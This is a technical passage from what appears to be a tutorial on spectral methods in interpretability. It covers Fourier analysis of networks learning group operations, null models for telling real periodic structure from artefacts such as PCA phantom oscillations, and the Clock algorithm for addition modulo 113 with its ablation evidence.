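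Low and high frequencies have distinct meanings on an ordinary number line. If a language model learns from text in which 500 and 501 appear in similar contexts, the usual order reflects something about its data, and a low frequency describes a slow change with the size of the number. Listing 0 to 999 in steps of 7 would destroy that link and scatter the low-frequency power of a simple ramp across other frequencies. Listing every fifth month would likewise separate neighbouring months.

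### When ab differs from ba

If ab and ba differ, no relabelling can turn the operation into addition, because a + b always equals b + a. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended Fourier analysis to such cases. Its main example is S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Fourier analysis on a general group uses matrices in place of waves. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to every group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. For the cyclic group of order N, the matrix for n at frequency k is the rotation by 2πkn/N, whose entries are the cosines and sines of the DFT. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A matrix of dimension d has d² entries, so the seven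 representations have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries in total. These entries form a basis for all lists of 120 values, one for each element of S₅.

A sparse spectrum is less surprising with so few blocks of such unequal size than with 56 frequencies. Random embeddings would have about 13% of their power in each representation of dimension 4 and 21% in each of dimension 5. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed, however, a single four-dimensional representation, the standard one, accounted for 93% of the variance in the input embeddings. The sign representation, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, accounted for the other 7%.

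Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the hidden layer multiplies the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and that the output layer scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the trace equals 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/N), so the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on circles, is a special case. In the neurons that used the standard representation, terms in ρ(ab) explained only 11% of the variance, while terms in ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone explained 77%. These shares were a poor guide to the terms' importance. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms left the loss unchanged, but removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) terms raised it from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

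Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same group and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same group element gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. In their account, each input's contribution to a neuron depends only on the input's coset, and the two contributions cancel when the product is in a particular coset, such as the one that moves object 1 to place 5. Neurons of this kind that cover all 25 combinations of object and place together identify the product.

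Almost every neuron took nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help each neuron detect more cleanly whether the contributions cancel. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups of researchers had described the neurons correctly. Each neuron uses one irreducible representation and is also nearly constant on cosets. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the neurons' weights are projections of these vectors. A complete circuit therefore takes 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other four-dimensional representation, which explains why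 networks learned the standard representation more often.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account cannot hold, and got results in the same direction. They therefore used a stricter test, which converts each account into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network in less time than trying every input. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the programs from the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. The programs from their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and almost nothing for about half. A weak guarantee does not refute an account, because the conversion may give a bound that is too low. All three teams had the right group and a sparse spectrum, but this did not settle how the networks multiply.

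Cosets also need adapting for addition modulo 113, because a group of prime size has no subgroups apart from itself and {0}. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate cosets for such cases.

### Searching for an order

Searching for the order with the sparsest spectrum, as Nguyen's result might suggest, can make almost any data look periodic, because there are about 10¹⁸² ways to order 112 inputs and some of them will produce a wave. For example, if 112 random numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 1, are arranged to rise and then fall, the result is close to a triangle wave, with about 98% of its power at frequency 1. A whole embedding is harder to fit this way, since one order has to suit all 128 coordinates. But if an analyst sorts the inputs by a single neuron or principal component and then finds a wave in it, the sorting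 produced that wave.

The best way to avoid tuning the order to the result is to derive the group from the task before looking at the weights. For multiplication modulo 113, the inputs must be listed as successive powers of a generator. There are 48 generators, but switching between them only moves the same Fourier power values to different frequencies, and starting the list at another number changes only the phases. Neither choice affects the Gini coefficient, so Nguyen could not have tuned the order to reach 0.579.

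Theory supports this choice of basis in simple networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-layer networks with squared activations that train on the complete multiplication table of a finite group. It proves that each neuron almost surely converges to one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The theorem does not cover Nguyen's transformer. Theory also does not yet predict which representations a given run will select. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still identify the selected representations after training, and the selection varies with the seed. It is therefore reasonable to fix the group in advance and leave the frequencies open.

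A search can still be sound if it has few candidates and the effect is very large. Stander and colleagues tried all 156 subgroups of S₅ on every neuron. For each subgroup, they added up the neuron's variance within each coset and divided the sum by its total variance. The single-element subgroup has to be excluded, because each of its cosets contains one element and any function scores 0. A random function would score about 2 or more on every other subgroup except S₅ itself. Most neurons scored below 10⁻⁶ on at least one of these subgroups, far lower than 156 attempts could produce by chance.

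In a language model, the task often does not determine a group. The analyst should then list the candidate input orders before the analysis, report every order tried, and use the same one for all coordinates and neurons. An order found by search should also be tested on networks trained from other seeds, keeping the order fixed but allowing the peak frequencies to differ. Testing it on another layer of the same network is weaker because later layers inherit structure from the embedding, but this can still reveal an order that only fits the noise in one matrix.

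## Working out which spectra would appear without a periodic mechanism

A peak is evidence for a periodic mechanism only if it would be unlikely to appear without one. To judge this, an analyst needs a null model, which describes how the data could have arisen without the mechanism. The analyst generates many sets of vectors from the null model, analyzes each the same way as the real vectors, and counts how often a peak of the same height appears. Any search is part of the analysis, so an analyst who tried ten input orders on the real data has to try ten on every generated set too.

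The table lists four null models, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Null model | What it keeps | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | Number of inputs and dimensions | The vectors are not independent noise |
| Shuffled labels | The vectors themselves | The order of the inputs matters |
| Untrained network | Input encoding and architecture | The peak depends on training |
| Smooth surrogate | How similarity falls with distance | Gradual change along the inputs does not explain the peak |

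### Random embeddings

Suppose every entry of a 113 × 128 embedding matrix is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². For one coordinate, the cosine part of the DFT at frequency k is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{112} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{113}\right).$$

This is a sum of independent normal variables, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared cosines, or 113σ²/2. The sine part has the same variance and is independent of the cosine part, because the two waves are orthogonal. The power adds up the squares of both parts over 128 coordinates, which makes 256 squares:

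$$P_k = \frac{113\,\sigma^2}{2}\,\chi^2_{256}.$$

Here $\chi^2_m$ is the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables. It has mean m and variance 2m, so the standard deviation of the power relative to its mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \cdot 256}}{256} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 0.09.$$

The power at each frequency therefore varies by only about 9%, and the largest of the 56 values is typically about 20% above the average. The chance that any of them reaches five times the median is below 10⁻¹²⁰, so a peak of that height in an embedding cannot be noise.

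With d dimensions, the power at each frequency varies by $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its mean. A single neuron's weights on the 113 inputs have d = 1, so the variation is 100%. In roughly 80% of random draws, at least one of the 56 frequencies will exceed five times the median power. That cut-off is therefore almost useless for a neuron, though it is extremely strict for an embedding. Nguyen used a cut-off of five times the median norm, which is 25 times the median power. Noise would reach it in about two neurons in a million.

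Real embeddings often have most of their variance in a few directions. When they do, d should be the effective number of dimensions, which is the participation ratio of the variances along the principal components. If d is 10, noise varies by about 32%.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the same random matrix look much less even. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the first component has nearly four times the average variance and the last has almost none. This happens because PCA finds the directions with the most variance in this particular sample and sorts them, whereas the DFT uses waves fixed in advance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, saw this sorting effect in simulations whose true spectrum was flat.

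The random matrix is too easy to reject as a baseline, because if a network gives neighbouring inputs similar vectors, for whatever reason, its spectrum will not be flat.

### Shuffled labels

Label shuffling assigns the real vectors to the inputs at random and recalculates the spectrum. It keeps the vectors' lengths and the correlations between coordinates, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate an effective dimension. The spectrum averaged over many shuffles is flat. Any frequency could have a tall peak by chance, so the analyst should compare the tallest peak in the real spectrum with the tallest peak in each shuffle.

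The analyst must shuffle whole vectors, because shuffling each coordinate separately would break the correlations between coordinates, and the null spectra would then usually vary too little. A shuffle can test only for structure that it destroys. For example, *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, a neuroscience study, shuffles the identities of recorded cells 10,000 times to find how much variance each principal component would explain by chance. This breaks the correlations between cells but preserves the order in time, so it could not test for a rhythm.

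Shuffling the inputs destroys smoothness as well as periodicity. The list 0, 1, 2, …, 999 has 61% of its power at frequency 1. After shuffling, each frequency holds 0.2% of the power on average, and the tallest peak typically holds around 1.4%. A shuffle test therefore rejects the null overwhelmingly, even though the list only increases and has no period. *An Eigenvalue test for spatial principal component analysis* describes a similar limit in genetics, where earlier tests could only diagnose whether a spatial pattern was present.

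### Phantom oscillations

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA can produce waves from data that contain no oscillations. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that this happens when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of one another. Both conditions are common in neuroscience.

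As with the circle of seasons, when similarity depends only on the distance around a cycle, the matrix of inner products is circulant, so the principal components are waves. Their variances follow the DFT of the similarity profile. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, the variances are largest at low frequencies, so PCA finds a slow wave first, then faster ones. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection between components and waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every lattice point.

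A list with two ends does not have an exactly circulant matrix, but for long lists it comes close. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used this to analyse a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus an independent random step. With many more dimensions than steps, component k is the wave cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n the number of steps, and its share of the variance is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

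The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The predicted shapes very closely matched those from a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Because the walk has two ends, the first component's wave completes half a cycle and the second's completes a full cycle. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which an analyst could easily mistake for an unfinished circle.

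The DFT of a random walk is also concentrated in the lowest frequencies. Its expected power at frequency k is proportional to 1/sin²(πk/N), the same as for the ramp 0, 1, 2, …. Subtracting the best-fit line removes about 60% of the walk's variance on average, but most of what remains is still at low frequencies.

Small shifts produce waves in a different way. If a signal f(t) arrives slightly early or late, by an amount ε that varies between recordings, then

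$$f(t-\varepsilon) \approx f(t) - \varepsilon f'(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 f''(t).$$

The recordings differ mainly by multiples of f′, so the first component is shaped roughly like f′, and the next resembles f″. For a single bump, f′ rises and then falls below zero, and f″ has three lobes. The components therefore look like waves of increasing frequency, although every recording contains just one bump.

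The same problem arose earlier in population genetics, where waves on maps of principal components can appear simply because organisms that live close together are genetically similar, as Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*. Some population geneticists had interpreted these waves as traces of ancient migrations. The paper's method corrects for the effect by adding a model of spatial similarity to the PCA.

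Neither of the two warning signs of phantom oscillations given in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) is reliable on its own. The first is that each component has its own frequency. On a cycle, though, the sine and cosine at a frequency have equal variance, so phantoms come in pairs and form circles. The second is that lower frequencies explain more variance, but the lowest frequency need not come first. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a pattern of 250 values from random steps, made 1,000 copies with random shifts around the cycle, and applied PCA. Every shift is equally likely, so the covariance is close to circulant, and each wave's variance is proportional to the pattern's own power at that frequency. The first component therefore has the pattern's strongest frequency, whether or not it is the lowest.

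More specialised methods do not necessarily help. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a variant of PCA that is designed to detect rotations and can find them where none exist.

### Smooth surrogates

A smooth surrogate is a random set of vectors in which similarity falls with distance as it does in the real data. One way to make such surrogates is:

1. Centre the real vectors and calculate $c_\delta$, the average inner product of two vectors δ steps apart.
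2. Fit a smoothly falling curve to $c_\delta$.
3. Draw random vectors whose expected inner products follow the fitted curve, with the same effective number of dimensions as the real ones.
4. Apply the full analysis to each set, including any detrending, and compare the powers frequency by frequency.

The second step is essential, because the power spectrum contains exactly the same information as $c_\delta$:

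$$P_k = N\sum_{\delta=0}^{N-1} c_\delta\, e^{-2\pi i k\delta/N}.$$

Surrogates that matched the measured $c_\delta$ exactly would have the same expected spectrum as the data, so the test could never reject them. If the vectors have period 10, similarity rises again at distances 10, 20 and so on. The fitted curve must leave out these rises because the test is meant to detect them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse a process that makes a convenient surrogate, in which each vector is the previous one times 1 − α, plus random noise. With α = 0 it is a random walk, and with α = 1 it is independent noise. In between, writing ρ = 1 − α, the power is approximately proportional to

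$$\frac{1}{1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos(2\pi k/N)}.$$

The expected spectrum falls steadily from the lowest frequency to the highest, with no separate peaks. With ρ = 0.9, the power near frequency 0 is 361 times the power at period 2. A test would easily reject this null for a spectrum with a few tall peaks and low power between them, like that of the modulo 113 embedding.

A circle of months would not reject the smooth null, because smoothness alone predicts a single slow wave around the year. The circle could still be meaningful, but the spectrum can't show whether it is. A peak that does reject the smooth null doesn't prove that the network computes with it, since the peak could come, for example, from how often each number occurs in the training text.

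### Untrained networks and repeated seeds

An untrained network has the same architecture and input encoding as the trained one, but random weights. With one-hot inputs, its embedding matrix is a random matrix, so it adds nothing to the random-matrix null. The untrained network is much more useful as a baseline for activations, particularly when the input encoding is periodic.

Suppose a model receives the numbers 000 to 999 as three separate digits, and the analyst records the vector at the last one. Before the first layer, this vector is the embedding of the last digit (plus a constant for its position), so it repeats every ten numbers. With random digit embeddings, all the power is at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. On average, the first four have 22% each and period 2 has 11%. Even an untrained model would therefore have a spectrum that looks very sparse, with peaks at only five of 500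 possible frequencies, and that easily passes a shuffling test.

Smooth surrogates would not detect this, since the digit embeddings don't vary smoothly. An untrained network doesn't reproduce the smoothness that a trained one learns from its data, so a study of activations needs both smooth surrogates and an untrained network as controls.

Retraining from other seeds shows whether a peak was an accident of one run, but it is not a null model. It can't rule out phantom oscillations, because the same smooth data would probably produce the same slow waves every time. Retraining is more informative when the frequencies change, as in modular addition, where the selected frequencies vary with the seed while the task and input encoding stay the same. The task and encoding therefore can't have determined the frequencies on their own.

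### Number embeddings in a nuclear-physics model

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The data covered 3,363 nuclei, with up to 118 protons and 178 neutrons, and each number had its own learned embedding. In the first three principal components, the embeddings formed a helix in numerical order. Because the embeddings could plausibly vary smoothly with the number of protons or neutrons, the researchers asked whether principal component analysis could have produced the helix from smooth variation alone.

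The first check was to keep only the leading principal components, set the others to zero and run the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy. This shows that the network relies on those components, but phantom components could pass the same test, because a network that predicts a smoothly varying quantity would also need mostly the slow waves, which hold most of the variance.

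For their second check, they looked for structure beyond what noise would produce, and found that the embeddings of even proton numbers were separate from those of odd ones. This is better evidence because an even-odd split is a wave of period 2, where a smooth null has the least power. The split also has a known physical cause, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a pairing term that depends on whether the proton and neutron numbers are even or odd. However, they compared the patterns by eye and did not generate surrogates.

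The even-odd split does not confirm the slower turns of the helix. A similar helix appeared in a network trained on values calculated from a nuclear theory. If that theory was the standard formula, its only periodic term is pairing, so the slower turns need not reflect a period in the data. The network still appears to use the helix, whether or not smoothness produced it, because stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant, and increasing its radius sharpened the curves in predicted energy.

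### Harmonics in a vision model's curve detectors

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested a spectrum against an explicit null. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves of particular orientations. Their method groups directions in the activations into blocks, and one 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation. They showed the network synthetic curves at 1,800 orientations and took the Fourier transform of the block's contribution over 360°. The first frequency, or harmonic, completes one cycle over 360°, and the second has the same value for curves 180° apart.

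For the null, they kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced everything else with noise of equal total power, drawn independently for each orientation. The last row of the table, which is not from their study, gives the expected shares for a high-dimensional random walk that returns to its starting point, where harmonic $k$ has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$.

| Share of variance | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
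|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Closed random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% |

Fel and colleagues conclude that the higher harmonics are real structure inherited from the network. The measured second and third harmonics are more than 300 times larger than under the null, so noise did not produce them. The block did not create them either, because an input with only the first harmonic gave an output with only the first harmonic.

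That conclusion holds, but it is weaker than the factor of 300 suggests. The noise spreads its power over about 900 harmonics, leaving little in each, while any smooth response concentrates its power in the first few. The random walk has no mechanism for encoding 180° or 120° symmetry, yet it has nearly as much power as observed at the second harmonic and more than half as much at the third. With at most 16 dimensions, the random walk's power at each harmonic would vary by 25% or more, so the difference at the second is unremarkable. The observed excess is larger at the third and fourth, but a different smooth null would distribute its power differently across the harmonics.

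The curve detectors suggest such a null. Each responds to a narrow range of orientations, and their responses are much like shifted copies of one bump that together cover the circle. A population like this has higher harmonics because a narrow bump is not a pure sine wave, even if no neuron represents the second harmonic separately. Fel and colleagues cite better evidence for the second harmonic, an earlier observation that some families of curve-detecting neurons respond in the same way to curves 180° apart. These neurons have no first harmonic, which shifted copies of a single narrow bump would not explain.

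## From spectrum to algorithm: addition modulo 113

Random vectors or gradual change along the inputs would not explain the six peaks in the modulo 113 embedding, but the peaks do not show how the network adds two numbers. Nanda and colleagues worked this out by following the waves from the embedding to the logits, then tested their account by changing parts of the network.

They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. They used a weight decay of 1, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. After training, the loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

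### The Clock algorithm

The algorithm treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues called it Fourier multiplication, and "Clock" is a later name. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it has four steps:

1. For each key frequency k, the embedding supplies $\cos w_k a$ and $\sin w_k a$ for the first number, and the same for the second.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply waves in a by waves in b, and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Writing $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles, the identities are:

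$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compare its angle with the sum:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the key frequencies, each with its own coefficient.

Only step 2 multiplies one activation by another. In step 3, $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ are fixed numbers for each answer, so the network can store them as weights. No step has to subtract 113, because a cosine repeats after a full turn.

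For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is 44/113 of a turn around the circle, since 14 × 100 leaves remainder 44 when divided by 113. The number 50 is at 22/113. These angles add up to 66/113, which is the angle for 37. At frequency 35, the angles for 100 and 50 are 110/113 and 55/113. They add up to a full turn plus 52/113, and 52/113 is the angle for 37 at that frequency.

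### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency identifies the answer. Because 113 is prime, $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ reaches 1 only when c is correct. At frequency 14, however, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, since 8 steps are almost exactly one turn. Every other frequency has an equally close rival at some other distance. The network's five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding their cosines with equal coefficients gives:

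| Distance from the right answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The best wrong answer is 16 steps away, so the correct answer's lead is 2.41. With one frequency, the lead would be 0.0015. To reach the measured loss, five frequencies need coefficients of about 7 each, whereas a single frequency would need a coefficient of about 10,000, which weight decay penalizes heavily. In the trained network, however, the coefficients for frequencies 42 and 52 are about 1.5 times as large as those for the other three. This moves the best wrong answer to 22 steps away, where the sum is about half its maximum.

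This explains why the network uses several frequencies but not why it uses only five. With all 56, the sum would be 56 at the right answer and −½ at every other, a larger gap than any smaller set gives.

### Where the multiplication happens

An attention head can multiply, because it computes weights from the input and applies them to vectors that also depend on the input. Let g(n) be the vector that a head passes on from the number n. Less than half a percent of the attention stays at the equals sign, so the weights on a and b add up to almost 1. The weight on a is close to ½ + h(a) − h(b), where h is a wave at a single frequency. The head's output is therefore approximately

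$$\tfrac12\,[g(a)+g(b)] + [h(a)-h(b)]\,[g(a)-g(b)].$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives −h(a)g(b) and −h(b)g(a), which are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, as step 2 requires. (It also gives h(a)g(a) and h(b)g(b), which the algorithm does not need.)

Two of the four heads compute such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads both have attention waves at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, and they pass on nearly the same vectors. When the residual stream adds their outputs, the terms containing h cancel, leaving only g(a) + g(b). This pair therefore amplifies the embedding's waves at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small, and that the network therefore benefits from using two heads to amplify it.

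The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must then come mainly from the MLP. ReLU can supply them because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and |x| rises on both sides of zero, roughly as x² does. If a neuron receives $x = \cos w_k a + \cos w_k b$, then x² contains $2\cos w_k a\cos w_k b$. The polynomial fit that works for 433 of the 512 neurons shows that the products are present, but not exactly how ReLU forms them, and networks with the same peaks can form them differently.

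### Reading the output weights

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence for the algorithm: periodic structure in every part of the network, the output weights, fits to individual neurons, and ablations. Only the ablations change the network; the other three are spectral evidence, which describes its weights and activations. The output weights nonetheless come close to establishing one step of the algorithm.

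The MLP reaches the logits through the product $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, which has a row for each answer and a column for each neuron. The residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP, but removing that path left accuracy at 100% and the loss below 10⁻⁶, so $W_L$ accounts for nearly everything. A DFT along the answers shows that only the five key frequencies have appreciable size:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \left(\mathbf{c}_k u_k^{T} + \mathbf{s}_k v_k^{T}\right).$$

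Here $\mathbf{c}_k$ and $\mathbf{s}_k$ list $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$ for all 113 answers, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions in the space of neurons. The sum has ten terms, so its rank is 10, and the part of $W_L$ it omits has less than 0.55% of the norm of $W_L$. The sixth frequency in the embedding does not appear in the sum.

According to step 3, the neuron activations along $u_k$ should then be proportional to $\cos w_k(a+b)$, and those along $v_k$ to $\sin w_k(a+b)$. Nanda and colleagues took the two-dimensional DFT of these activations:

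| Frequency | Coefficient of cos·cos along $u_k$ | Coefficient of sin·sin along $u_k$ | Variance explained by $\cos w_k(a+b)$ | Variance along $v_k$ explained by $\sin w_k(a+b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The signs and sizes of the coefficients matter because a single product would contain equally large waves in a + b and a − b. With these coefficients, the wave in a − b is at most 4% as large as the wave in a + b.

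Five cosines of the form $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, each with one fitted coefficient, explain 95% of the variance in the logits. The 433 well-fitted neurons fall into groups by frequency, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14. Each group affects the logits only through waves at its own frequency.

This is strong evidence for steps 3 and 4 but weaker evidence for step 2. If a network answers correctly and its output weights contain only five frequencies, the activations feeding into those weights must roughly follow the cosine and sine of the summed angle, however the earlier layers produced them. The same limit applies to the readout test that Kim and colleagues repeated on their image generator. The generator has no unembedding matrix, so they estimated the readout directions from activations recorded with the correct image already in place. The expected waves explained 87% to 96% of the variance.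 That result is still spectral, because they did not test whether removing any of these frequencies would change the output.

### Replacing and removing parts

The interventions replaced parts of the trained network with what the algorithm predicts, or removed what it depends on:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention weights made exactly linear in the waves | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
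| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons reduced to waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MLP activations reduced to the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ten output directions removed | 5.27 |
| Logits reduced to the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The improvements are small. Accuracy was already 100%, and the fall in loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ means the correct answer's lead grew by only about 1.2, from roughly 15. The ablation therefore removed noise, or remnants of memorised pairs, that slightly hurt the network.

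The results in two of the rows follow from the 0.55% residual and are not separate confirmations. Since $W_L$ is almost exactly a rank-10 matrix, it passes on almost nothing outside the ten output directions, so keeping only those directions is almost certain to preserve the logits, and removing them is almost certain to destroy them. The two changes to the neurons are more informative because they test whether the fitted waves capture what matters in each neuron's activation.

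Removing a single frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply only for the five key frequencies. All 56 ablations removed the same kind of component, so the other 51 serve as controls.

Suppose instead that a network acted as a lookup table, with a logit of L for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Its logits would have equal power at all 56 frequencies, and removing any five would lower the correct answer's logit by only 9%. The ablation therefore shows that the trained network's output depends on five particular waves, which is not true of every network that adds correctly. It cannot show how the network produced those waves, because it edits the logits after the network has computed them.

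Networks trained from four other seeds gave the same result, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons to add modulo 31 and found that a trigonometric function fitted to the logits classified every unseen pair correctly. By changing how training distributes the learning signal, they raised the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer from about 154 to 254 out of 256. The Fourier-based computation stayed the same, so the same algorithm can be spread across different numbers of neurons.

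Some networks appear to use the algorithm without a sparse embedding, so looking only for tall peaks in the embedding can miss it. Nanda and colleagues trained several networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. In two of them, the Gini coefficient of the embedding was only about 0.25, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks trained with weight decay on various shares of the same data. Yet both had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, and cosines at six or seven key frequencies explained 86% and 89% of the variance in their logits.

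### Following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the logit ablations throughout training to find when the mechanism develops. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the constant and the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. A network that has memorised its training pairs spreads that information over many frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low. When the network starts to rely on the Clock algorithm for those pairs, its excluded loss rises.

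| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network thus learned the algorithm over thousands of epochs in which its test loss hardly changed. It generalised when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which had been masking the new one. In runs without weight decay or any other regularisation, the networks did not generalise and the excluded loss did not rise, so the algorithm apparently never formed.

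The Gini coefficients of the embedding and of $W_L$ rose slowly at first and then sharply during cleanup, so a sparse spectrum was a late sign of the mechanism in this network. An analyst who tracked only sparsity would have placed the change close to generalisation and missed most of the 8,000 epochs before it.

Both measures have the drawback of needing the list of key frequencies, which an analyst gets from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest a variant that calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) avoids frequencies. Its "Fourier fraction" averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, and divides the variance of these averages by the neurons' total variance. The result is 1 if every neuron depends only on a + b. Despite its name, the measure does not test for sparsity, since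 neurons that depended on a + b through all 56 frequencies would also score 1.

The ablation also calculates its waves over all 12,769 pairs, and including the training pairs can make a memorising network look better than it is. Of the 113 pairs with a given sum, about 34 are in the training set. If a network has memorised these and gives scattered wrong answers for the other 79, the waves in a + b still contain a weak trace of the correct answer, and the restricted logits apply it to all 113 pairs. With a memorised logit of 20, the trace would be about 0.5. That could be enough to rank the correct answer first, but the loss would stay near the level of guessing. Restricted loss is therefore fairly safe from this effect, but it can inflate restricted accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues also plot.

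### Keeping and removing frequencies in bilingual networks

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, built a small version of the problem of why language models generalise across languages. Each transformer learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two "languages" with separate tokens for the numbers. They checked 100 networks, 20 for each of five sets of training tasks, using the same architecture, 30% training share and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues.

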